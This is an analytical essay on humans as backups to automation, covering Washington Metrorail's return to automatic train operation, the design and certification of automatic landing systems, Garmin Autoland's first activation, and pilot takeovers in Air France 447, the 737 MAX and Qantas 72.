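Accidents also happened under manual driving. In 2004 a train hit another at Woodley Park because its driver, who was probably not fully alert, failed to apply the brakes. The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Report* listed as a contributing factor that nothing stopped a train from rolling backwards in manual mode. During the manual period after 2009, a driver at Farragut moved a train without permission, despite a speed command of zero, and hit a stationary train. Both drivers were injured, according to DCist's *Report Finds Train Operator in Farragut Crash Had History of Safety Violations*.

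Driving by hand routinely caused delays. Before the Fort Totten accident, managers had sent the driver of train 214 for retraining because manual driving kept putting the train behind schedule and delaying others. Drivers tend to hold back when approaching a queue of trains, as this driver did on the day of the accident, while the automation runs closer to the limit.

It is hard to tell how much of the time saved since 2024 comes from automatic driving, because Metrorail raised its speeds as part of the same project. Before the 2009 accident, the Red Line had a limit of 59 mph on track fit for 75, even under automatic driving. On the 2.68 miles between Rockville and Shady Grove, travelling at 75 mph instead of 59 would save at most 35 seconds, whether the train was driven manually or automatically.

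The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent regulator, had to agree to the change on each line. It agreed for the Red Line on 9 December 2024, the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May 2025, and the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 12 June 2025, according to its *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Rail Yard* (2026). Drivers stayed in the cabs after the change.

### Red signals and missed platforms

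Two counts offer a rough comparison between manual and automatic driving, and they point in opposite directions.

| | Before the return | During and after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Red signals passed, whole system | 9 in 2023, 14 in 2024 | 11 or 12 in 2025 |
| Platforms overrun | 144 in 2023, whole system | 217 to 220 on the Red Line alone, December 2024 to April 2025; 1,904 in 2025, whole system |

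Passing a red signal means moving beyond a stop signal without permission, which can put a train in the path of another. The agency had reported no such case in automatic mode up to June 2025. This is encouraging, but automatic and manual driving are used in different conditions. The WMSC explains that the count includes rail yards and maintenance vehicles, where nobody uses automatic driving. Drivers also take over when trains in both directions share one track, when a signal fails at a junction, and in severe weather, which leaves the simpler journeys to automation. The fall from 14 to 11 is also too small to be more than weak evidence of improvement. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a split at least that favourable to 2025 would happen about one time in three.

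There were too many overruns to attribute to chance. The WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) defines a station overrun as a stop beyond the marker for eight-car trains at the end of the platform. By 28 January 2025, seven weeks after the approval, the Red Line had recorded 133 overruns, 119 of them in automatic mode. Calculating a rate for each mode would require the number of stops made in each, but the total was already close to that for the whole system in all of 2023.

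Some of these overruns may have involved unneeded takeovers. Metrorail identified two buttons that drivers were pressing as possible causes. One stops automatic operation and the other cancels a station stop. Metrorail told drivers not to press the cancel button, and to stop automatic operation only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was still going faster than 20 mph at a marker 150 feet from the stopping point. At 20 mph a train covers that distance in about five seconds, so the driver is again a backup with a few seconds to decide, although a mistake here usually means a missed platform.

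People disagree about whether a missed platform is a safety matter. Some argue that it is not, because train protection still keeps other trains away and passengers mostly lose time, so counting overruns alongside collisions is misleading. Overruns made up about two thirds of the 2,782 safety events that Metrorail reported in 2025. The WMSC (2026) replies that an overrunning train could hit workers or equipment on the track, and that passengers cannot easily escape, and police cannot easily board, when a train has missed the platform. The fatal overrun at Shady Grove supports the WMSC's view, but it happened at high speed on slippery rails, with a train parked beyond the platform. A train that stops ten feet too far on a dry day is in much less danger, and the raw count does not distinguish between the two.

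After software changes and extra checks on drivers, the Green and Yellow lines had fewer overruns than the Red Line had at first. Overruns increased again when the remaining lines switched to automation.

### The 2026 inspection

If years of automatic driving erode drivers' skills, the decline should show when they have to take over. The WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (April 2026) appears to contain an early sign of this. It reports six red signals passed in the first 98 days of 2026, compared with 12 in all of 2025, and describes the higher rate as statistically significant.

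A simple calculation does not support that description. At the 2025 rate of 12 a year, trains would pass an average of about 3.2 red signals in 98 days (12 × 98 ÷ 365). If these events occurred independently at that steady rate, the chance of six or more would be about one in nine (0.11 by a Poisson test), and researchers usually require one in 20 or less. The test also assumes that 12 a year was the true underlying rate, and allowing for luck in the 2025 total raises the chance to about one in six. The rate may have risen, but six events are too few to establish that.

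One reason to take the figures more seriously is that drivers did less manual driving on the main lines after the return to automation, so the same number of red signals passed under manual control would mean a higher rate per manually driven mile. Testing for skill decay would require that rate and data on each driver's recent practice.

The individual cases suggest other explanations. In February 2025 a driver in the West Falls Church yard boarded the wrong train and took it past a red signal. A trainee and a supervisor directing movements in the yard both missed that the driver had named the wrong signal. Metrorail's investigators blamed the driver's inexperience and lack of awareness. In December 2024 another driver passed a red signal and moved 210 feet against the normal direction of traffic, on the first day driving without an instructor. These drivers were still learning, as many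 of the staff in Shanghai probably were, rather than losing an old skill.

The inspection examined a more dangerous kind of manual driving, in which the driver switches off the train's protection so that it can move after losing its speed commands. Metrorail's rules allow this only as a last resort and normally limit the train to 15 mph. On 20 February 2026, a driver in this mode passed a red signal near West Falls Church station, and failing to keep to the restricted speed was a contributing factor.

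The inspector then checked an episode from two days earlier, when four trains lost their speed commands at Capitol South station. The controller handled the first correctly, having its passengers get off, giving it a clear stretch of track and telling the driver to keep to 15 mph. The controller also gave the other three clear track, but didn't have their passengers get off or tell their drivers the speed limit. All three left within about 15 minutes, late in the evening. The WMSC also noted that the rulebook contradicted itself about how much clear track such a train needs. The control room failed to follow a rarely used procedure, so the episode provides little evidence about how well the drivers could drive.

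Drivers still get some practice driving by hand. They must switch to manual before entering a stretch where both directions share a track, and the WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) found that they had done so on all five trains it checked. But the amount of practice this gives them depends on where repairs and faults occur, whereas the 1988 rule set aside time for it every week. Ordinary driving is also not enough practice for an emergency, and the WMSC's 2025 audit found that Metrorail gave drivers no refresher training on incidents and emergencies.

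## Automatic landing: why the pilot is not the backup in the last hundred feet

Pilots landing an airliner in fog can't simply stop if they distrust the automation, as a Metrorail driver can, and in the last hundred feet they have only seconds to do anything else. For failures this fast, Bainbridge advised building an automatic response or not building the plant. Engineers built such a response for landing in the thickest fog, and airlines now plan the end of these landings without relying on a pilot to take over.

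### From the glide path to the runway

In fog, an airliner can follow radio beams from the instrument landing system, which mark the line of the runway and the glide path, a slope of about three degrees down to the runway. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it has strayed from each, and the autopilot steers it back while an autothrottle holds the speed.

The beams become less accurate near the ground because buildings reflect them. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), a British government team formed just after the Second World War, got round this by splitting the landing into stages, as Ferrier describes in *Blind Faith* (2024). The autopilot followed the glide path down to about 200 feet. It then stopped following that beam and held the aircraft's attitude and speed, so the aircraft kept descending along much the same line. At about 70 feet the autothrottle began to reduce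 power and the autopilot raised the nose to soften the landing, a manoeuvre called the flare. In a crosswind an aircraft flies with its nose pointing slightly into the wind, so just before touchdown the autopilot swung the nose into line with the runway.

BLEU at first used a magnetic cable for direction and a radio altimeter for height in the final stages, as its superintendent, Charnley, explained in *Blind Landing*. Better radio transmitters made the cable unnecessary in the 1960s. Some later systems replaced the attitude-holding stage with more precise control based on motion sensors, but the sequence is otherwise much the same today. After touchdown, the autopilot can keep using the runway beam to hold the aircraft on the centre line.

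An aircraft flying at 140 knots on a three-degree slope descends about 12 feet every second, so the last 100 feet take about eight seconds, or slightly more because of the flare. If the automation failed in that time, a pilot would have to notice, choose between landing and climbing away, and get a heavy aircraft to respond, perhaps while seeing only fog.

American officials at first wanted to keep the pilot flying. What is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked on small radio beacons along the runway edges to show the runway's outline on a cockpit screen. BLEU had considered the same idea and decided that it would give pilots more work and too little information. In 1961 the FAA sent an airliner to Bedford for three months of trials with the British system. The trials persuaded the FAA that full automation was safe, although it kept working on its own idea for some time. The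 manufacturers did not present automatic landing as a replacement for pilots. Majendie (1963), in *Automatic Landing*, written at the company building the equipment for the Trident airliner, concluded that the system would change neither the size of the crew nor a pilot's basic responsibilities.

### Disconnecting or carrying on

When a fail-passive landing system fails, it disconnects without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilot must take over and either land or climb away. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2022), requires such a system to detect and neutralise all but the rarest failures before they significantly affect the aircraft's trim, flight path or attitude.

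A fail-operational system completes the landing after a first failure. The Trident had three channels doing the same job, and if one channel's output differed from that of the other two, the system disconnected it and continued the landing. EASA requires a fail-operational system that has lost its spare capacity to behave as a fail-passive one, so a second failure would still leave the pilot with a steady aircraft.

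The crew's instructions give a different height for each design. At the decision height, the crew must be able to see enough of the runway or its lights to land. If they cannot, they must go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. For a fail-passive landing in fog, the decision height is often about 50 feet, roughly four seconds from the ground. If the automation disconnects below that, the pilot has already seen the runway and has some chance of finishing the landing by eye.

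The alert height, usually 100 or 200 feet, depends on the equipment rather than on what the crew can see. If part of a fail-operational system fails above that height, the crew abandon the approach, but if it fails below, they let the aircraft land because the remaining channels can complete the landing. In the thickest fog there may be no decision height, and the crew need not see the runway before touchdown. They have checked that the spare channels are working while there was still time to abandon the approach, so they don't have to act if a single part fails in the last few seconds. They need to take over only if the whole system fails.

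### One accident in ten million landings

Manufacturers can design a landing system without relying on the pilot as a backup only if total failure is rare enough, and the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) helped to set that standard. Roy Easson, who worked at BLEU from 1955 to 1958, recalled in *The development of Automatic Landing* that the unit, the airworthiness authorities, the manufacturers and two British airlines turned the safety requirement into maximum tolerable failure rates. The target was no more than one accident in ten million landings.

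Test flights could not show that the accident rate was as low as one in ten million. BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958. Even if none had ended in an accident, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. Showing one in ten million would take about 30 million landings without an accident, and by 1980 the Trident fleet had made only about 50,000 automatic landings in service. Engineers therefore had to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, and certification still works largely this way.

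EASA allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic control below the decision height at most once in a thousand approaches. Total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which in European airworthiness rules generally means a probability of about one in ten million per flight hour or less.

Under these limits, safety depends much more on the pilot with a fail-passive system than with a fail-operational one. If a fail-passive system disconnected once in a thousand approaches, the pilot could mishandle at most one disconnection in 10,000 without exceeding BLEU's target. If a fail-operational system failed completely once in ten million landings, the risk would stay at the target even if every such failure caused a crash.

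For both designs, EASA says manufacturers should still show that a pilot can go around by hand from any point down to touchdown, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The flight test typically involves ten go-arounds, with simulator tests where necessary. Ten successes show that the manoeuvre is possible, but they are far too few to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000. The test pilot also expects the failure.

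Unneeded takeovers are a hazard too. Easson recalled that the Trident's early equipment had "nuisance disconnects", in which it disconnected when nothing important was wrong. Engineers eventually fixed this by allowing a little play in the switches that compared the channels. EASA now requires special precautions against redundant channels disconnecting together.

Another rule covers the head-up display that some aircraft have for use if the automatic landing system fails. The display projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Under EASA's rules, faults in it must not "lead a pilot to disengage a satisfactorily functioning autopilot and obey the malfunctioning display". The display is meant to improve the human fallback, but a pilot who trusted a faulty one could crash an aircraft that the autopilot was landing safely.

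### The NASA outcome tree

In the 1970s some engineers hoped to save money by giving the pilot a larger role again. An independent landing monitor would check the automatic landing using separate information, warn the crew of trouble and guide them if they took over. Airlines might then need less redundancy in the landing system. In the NASA contractor report *Information and Display Requirements for Independent Landing Monitors*, Karmarkar and Sorensen (1976) worked out how safe this arrangement would have to be.

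McDonnell Douglas had already built a monitor that used data from the automatic landing system to predict where the aircraft would touch down. Airlines did not widely accept it, mainly because connecting it to the landing system made it hard to guarantee that the landing system would still work properly.

Karmarkar and Sorensen set out the possible outcomes as a tree that branches first on whether the landing equipment fails, then on whether the monitors raise an alarm. If they do, the pilot takes over. Going around is safer than landing above a critical height, *h\**, but below it landing is safer, because an aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after the pilot begins the go-around. The critical height depends on the aircraft. In the report's example, a Boeing 737 could go around with its wheels 20 feet above the runway, but a 747 could not.

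The tree ends in six outcomes. The last column shows how much each adds to the risk of an accident, using simpler symbols than those in the report.

| Equipment | Alarm | What follows | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | Automatic landing | (1 − *q*)*s* |
| Sound | False, above *h\** | Pilot goes around | (1 − *q*)*r* × *βG* |
| Sound | False, below *h\** | Pilot lands by hand | (1 − *q*)*r* × *αL* |
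| Failed | None | Automation continues with the fault | *q* × *mu* |
| Failed | Real, above *h\** | Pilot goes around | *q*(1 − *m*) × *βG′* |
| Failed | Real, below *h\** | Pilot lands by hand | *q*(1 − *m*) × *αL′* |

Here *q* is the chance that the equipment fails during a landing, *r* the chance of a false alarm when it is working, and *m* the chance that the monitors miss a failure. *α* and *β* are the shares of the approach time below and above *h\**. The other letters are chances of an accident: *s* in a normal automatic landing, *u* in an automatic landing with an undetected fault, *L* and *G* in a manual landing and a go-around, respectively, after a false alarm, and *L′* and *G′* in the same manoeuvres after a real alarm. The total risk is the sum of the column.

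Accidents after false alarms therefore have their own entries, separate from accidents after real failures. After a false alarm, the aircraft could have landed itself safely, but a pilot has taken over and is flying it by hand close to the ground. The false-alarm entries correspond to the harm from spoiled operations in the simpler formula for live backups.

In their report, Karmarkar and Sorensen assumed that the equipment would run for about 700 hours between failures and that each landing would expose the aircraft to a failure for 250 seconds, which gives a failure in about one landing in 10,000. They also considered a strategy in which a pilot who took over high enough would continue to the runway by hand instead of going around. For such a landing without a landing monitor, they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million in clear weather and at 100% in the fog of Category III,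 the class of approaches with the lowest visibility.

In clear weather, the risk of an accident in which the equipment fails, the alarm works and the pilot continues by hand is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten billion landings. In Category III fog it is 1/10,000 × 1, or one in 10,000 landings, which is a thousand times BLEU's target. The equipment and the alarm are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the pilot can see.

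This calculation leaves out that a sensible pilot in fog would go around if there was enough height. But even if 99 failures in 100 ended in a safe go-around and only one left the pilot to land blind, the risk would still be one in a million, ten times the target. False alarms would add to that risk. A monitor that raised a false alarm in one of every 10,000 landings where nothing was wrong would force about as many takeovers as all the real failures. Karmarkar and Sorensen applied the worse of the two accident probabilities to both kinds of takeover, so they made no allowance for takeovers being easier after false alarms.

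They then compared ways of combining the independent monitor with the alarms already in the landing system. In one worked example, letting either trigger a takeover cut the risk almost a hundredfold but still missed the safety requirement. They preferred to have the pilot take over only when both gave an alarm, because this met the requirement with a monitor that would be easier to build. Under that rule, a false alarm from one monitor alone does not trigger a takeover, but the pilot gets no warning of a real failure if either monitor misses it.

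The figures were assumptions chosen to demonstrate a method, and Karmarkar and Sorensen called for simulator experiments because they had little data on pilots. Treating every blind landing as a catastrophe is also pessimistic, since an aircraft ten feet above the centre line may well come down safely whatever the pilot does. According to another contributor to the discussion Easson started, British researchers tested between 1975 and 1980 how well pilots could land by hand in poor visibility if a cheaper guidance system failed. The crews of one test aircraft landed by hand in fog many times from a decision height of 50 feet. A pilot who can see a little of the runway can evidently be a useful backup, which is the assumption behind fail-passive landings, so the NASA calculation is strongest where the pilot can see nothing.

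### Garmin's emergency landing, 20 December 2025

The American company Garmin designed its Emergency Autoland for small aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts what it is doing, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The idea came from a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

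Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* cites a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically because of the low pressure. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. On the way, it broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave it engaged.

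The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that Garmin and the FAA had not planned for this. Airliner systems for landing in Category III fog need double or triple redundancy. Garmin thought this would make its system too expensive for small aircraft. It argued for a lower standard because a flight without a working pilot will probably end in disaster anyway, and regulators generally agreed. If the alternative is almost certain death, even a system that failed one time in a hundred would be an enormous improvement. For two pilots who can still fly, the alternative is landing the aircraft themselves, and the same failure rate would be terrible. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed, so outsiders can't use real figures to compare the system with a capable pilot.

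The approved flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River Aviation defended the crew, noting that a pilot in command may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The company said the pilots chose to use every available tool in a complex and unpredictable situation and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, called the decision "conservative judgment", according to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

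A reader who commented on Ryan's article accepted that the crew might reasonably have kept the system on at first, in case they passed out. But the reader objected that the aircraft then flew level at 18,000 feet for ten minutes across a mountain range with no cabin pressure, when the pilots could have turned towards lower ground and descended almost at once. The reader suspected that fear or their training had kept the pilots from taking over.

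Both sides have a point. Low oxygen can impair pilots before they realise it, so a crew that has just lost pressure has an unusually good reason to distrust its own judgement. But that reason weakened the longer the masks kept working, and a conscious pilot could account for the terrain, which the system apparently did not do. The safe landing doesn't settle the matter, because the pilots would probably have landed safely too if they had taken over.

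The pilots had also become the backup to a system designed to work without one. The system was not programmed to go around, and the flight manual did not mention this limit. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it and take over near the ground, perhaps in the few seconds that the airliner rules are meant to protect. The system also restricted their use of the radio unless they cancelled it. The FAA opened an investigation, and Garmin said it was learning from the event. Better training and a fuller manual would help the next crew decide, and would cost much less than a third autopilot.

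### What the crew decide beforehand

The argument for leaving the pilot out applies only to a few seconds at the end of a flight, and to the narrow task of landing an aircraft on a marked runway and keeping it there. Controllers prepare for automatic landings by keeping aircraft and vehicles away from the radio antennas, where they could distort the beams, and by leaving larger gaps between landings. Each type of aircraft also has wind limits for automatic landing, which on the Boeing 747-400 are 25 knots for a headwind and 10 for a tailwind.

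The pilots decide whether to attempt the landing. They check the visibility, the wind and the equipment, and carry enough fuel to land somewhere else. Until the alert height, they abandon the approach if even one channel fails. The automation therefore flies the last hundred feet only after pilots have ruled out many of the harder landings, so its record there can't tell us how well it would work without them. Earlier in the flight, pilots also deal with many problems that no landing system can handle.

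Even this narrow task required expensive equipment. The landing system on another British airliner, the VC10, performed every function four times over, and a former avionics engineer recalled that the equipment rarely all worked at once. Some of the airline's pilots distrusted it and preferred to practise landing by hand. The airline cut back its use in 1974, after about 3,500 automatic landings, because it did not pay. The Trident's system was inaccurate at first and caused some hard landings, and inspectors later found fatigue cracks in the wings of several aircraft, which the airline scrapped rather than pay for repairs.

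## Airline pilots as backup to the autopilot

Airlines may leave the pilot out of the last hundred feet of a landing in fog, but they rely on two pilots for the rest of the flight. The autopilot does most of the flying, and the pilots watch it and take over when it disconnects. This way of flying is very safe, which suggests that live backups are not generally harmful. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents of any kind, or roughly one in 630,000 flights.

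The airline safety record can't show how much of the safety comes from the pilots, because no airline carries passengers without them. Accident rates also fell over decades while airlines were reducing cockpit crews. A long-haul airliner of the 1950s might have carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and machines later took over most of the work of those three. What pilots do when the automation stops or goes wrong is more useful evidence.

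### Air France 447, 1 June 2009

An Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that does not stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain had already left the cockpit, and two copilots were flying, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The aircraft hit the sea within four and a half minutes, killing everyone on board.

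The aircraft was flyable when the copilots took over. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found in their *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice disturbed the airspeed readings for only about a minute. Pilots should respond by setting a known nose angle and engine power, which keep the speed about right until the readings return. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled.

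Neither copilot called for the correct procedure, and neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recognise the stall. The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When a copilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

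This accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The copilots had to take over from the automation and do a task they had hardly ever done, when something was already wrong and they had seconds to work out what it was. But other crews had faced the same failure. During the investigation, the BEA examined 13 other cases in which A330s or similar Airbuses lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and apart from a few deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

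Thirteen good outcomes in fourteen would be a respectable value of *c*, the chance that a person catches a failure and corrects it. But the sample is small, and several of the 13 crews never identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. They probably avoided an accident because the best response was to change very little while the ice melted. A computer could also hold a steady nose angle and power for a minute, so the accident is partly an argument for automation that can handle more failures before it disconnects.

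### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots had, from the full system down to basic instruments and manual control, and counted significant errors in speed, altitude and course. They also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

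The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

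This result suggests that an hour of steering by hand may do little for the skill the Air France copilots most needed, which was working out what had gone wrong. However, the experiment doesn't prove that automation weakened that skill. It tested only sixteen pilots, and Casner and colleagues had no record of how well those pilots had done before years of automated flying. Researchers have tried a before-and-after comparison like this with doctors who use AI tools.

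A larger study also casts doubt on the reassuring half of the result. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots from one European airline fly a landing approach by hand, without computed guidance. Pilots in groups with less recent practice, particularly long-haul captains, followed the approach path less accurately. The two results are compatible if pilots who are out of practice can still fly safely but not very precisely. Safe control is usually enough for a pilot acting as a backup, as long as the pilot has correctly understood the situation.

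### The 737 MAX and the pilot Boeing assumed

Boeing's 737 MAX is a clear case of false confidence. Its new engines tended to push the nose up at steep angles, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

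The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS, its automatic nose-down system, relied on one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, the crew did not fully counter the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

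Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement easily and counter it immediately. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". American guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion and never from a single fault.

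The system could therefore be much less reliable because pilots were expected to respond to its faults. If a fault occurred once in 100,000 hours and would cause a crash unless the crew dealt with it, crews could mishandle only one case in 10,000 without exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures. Crews lost the aircraft in two of the three flights that the NTSB examined. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but two losses in three would be almost impossible if crews mishandled only one case in 10,000.

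When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger the system. On the real flights, that failure also caused false stall warnings, a shaking control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to find the dangerous problem among several others, while the simulator pilots had only one problem to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not allowed for this added difficulty.

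Other investigators added details missing from the NTSB's recommendations. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Indonesia's investigators found in their final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) that a mistaken view of how crews would respond had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable and allowed it to meet the certification rules.

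### The crew who recovered

The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before the crash. A different crew countered MCAS several times before the captain noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down and switched off the electric trim. The problem returned when the captain switched the trim back on, so the captain switched it off for the rest of the flight. With help from a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit, the crew flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand.

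Some pilots took this flight as proof that the crews who crashed were at fault. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, argued in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (2019) that poor airmanship was the decisive cause. A better crew might well have saved either flight, but a manufacturer sells to airlines all over the world, so the design has to be judged by the value of *c* for the crews who will fly the aircraft, on a bad day. The NTSB noted that even the crew who recovered did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots did cut off the trim, but the nose was already trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The trim apparently came back on before the final dive.

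After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. According to the Indonesian investigators, the log did not mention that the control column had shaken throughout the flight or that the crew had cut off the trim. The aircraft left the next morning with the same fault, and its new crew didn't know how the previous crew had recovered. A successful takeover protects later flights only if somebody reports it fully and the airline acts on the report.

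The NTSB made seven recommendations. Among other things, it asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Boeing meanwhile revised MCAS so that pilots would less often need to intervene. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Progress on confusing alerts has been slower. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) includes a new task to bring the alerting systems of large aeroplanes already in service up to current standards as far as possible.

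### Qantas 72, 7 October 2008

Pilots can also perform at their best when sensor data is false. A Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of wrong values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Two minutes later the flight control computers, acting on the false data, pushed the nose down sharply to prevent a stall that was not happening.

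The captain pulled back on the sidestick. The aircraft did not respond at first, and it had lost 690 feet by the time the nose came up. A second, smaller dive followed within minutes. Passengers and crew who were not strapped in had hit the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew were hurt, twelve of them seriously. The pilots flew on by hand despite repeated false stall and overspeed warnings, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

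Australia's investigators praised the crew's judgement, though the computers might have brought the aircraft back to level flight without the captain, because the false commands were brief and ended by themselves. The pilots' contribution is clearer in the fifty minutes afterwards. No procedure covered what had happened, and they had to decide which instruments to believe, whether to trust the automation again and where to land. The fault in the computers' logic had appeared only once in more than 28 million flight hours on these types, so pilots could not have trained for it.

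Both A330 crews had to judge a stall warning while other instruments were unreliable. The Qantas pilots ignored a false warning, while the Air France pilots ignored a real one. A rule such as "always obey the warning" would have helped the Air France crew but endangered the Qantas crew, so better training in diagnosis is more promising than teaching pilots more automatic reactions.

### Counting rescues

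Accident investigators study the takeovers that failed, but most successful takeovers leave little record because the aircraft lands safely. In 2013 a working group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots tried to fill part of this gap in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. The group used safety audits in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one in five normal flights. The group concluded that pilots regularly reduce risks and that the aviation system depends on them doing so, but that they sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene.

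In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA argued that safety research focuses too much on accidents and too little on the problems crews handle successfully. Researchers often attribute up to 80% of accidents to human error, which would be about 310 of the 388 accidents between 2007 and 2016. If crews handled a malfunction on one flight in five, they did so about 49 million times in the same decade, or more than 157,000 times for every accident attributed to human error. Holbrook and colleagues wanted safety managers to learn from these flights too, through interviews, voluntary reports and flight data.

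The ratio is a good reason to collect more data, but it does not measure how many lives crews save. Many malfunctions are trivial, and the aircraft would often have arrived safely without intervention. Estimating lives saved would require knowing the share of malfunctions that would have ended in an accident without the crew.

| Share of malfunctions that would cause an accident without the crew | Accidents prevented in the decade | Prevented for each accident blamed on people |
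|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 49,000 | about 157 |
| 1 in 157,000 | about 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 49 | about 0.16 |

Pilots prevented far more accidents than they caused if one malfunction in a thousand was dangerous, but fewer if it was one in a million. One in a million seems too low, because crews sometimes face engine failures, cabin pressure losses and smoke, and many of these require someone to act on today's aircraft. Pilots also do much that the audits don't count as handling a malfunction, such as avoiding storms. So pilots on existing airliners probably prevent many more accidents than they cause.

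That conclusion applies to aircraft designed to have pilots. An airliner designed to fly without them would respond automatically to many of the same malfunctions, but nobody knows how well. The "human error" figure is just as hard to interpret, since investigators may blame the crew for an accident that began when the automation disconnected and left them to handle a problem, as on Air France 447. Pilots may also be more careful than usual when an observer is sitting behind them.

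### Flying with one pilot awake

Short of removing the pilots, aircraft manufacturers have proposed having one pilot stay at the controls during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, so an airline could send two pilots where it now needs three or four. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for EASA, using interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

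Each solo period would last 120 to 150 minutes. European guidance already lets a pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up before flying again. Earlier research suggests grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The resting pilot would therefore be a slow backup in an emergency like that of Air France 447, which hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

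In the simulator, crews responded to an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as at other times, and the tests found no effect of grogginess on performance. However, pilots said it was hard to work as a crew again after one of them had been asleep, and most struggled to keep the newly woken pilot out of decisions for the required recovery time. One solo pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The solo pilots also reported being bored. There were few participants, so none of these results is conclusive.

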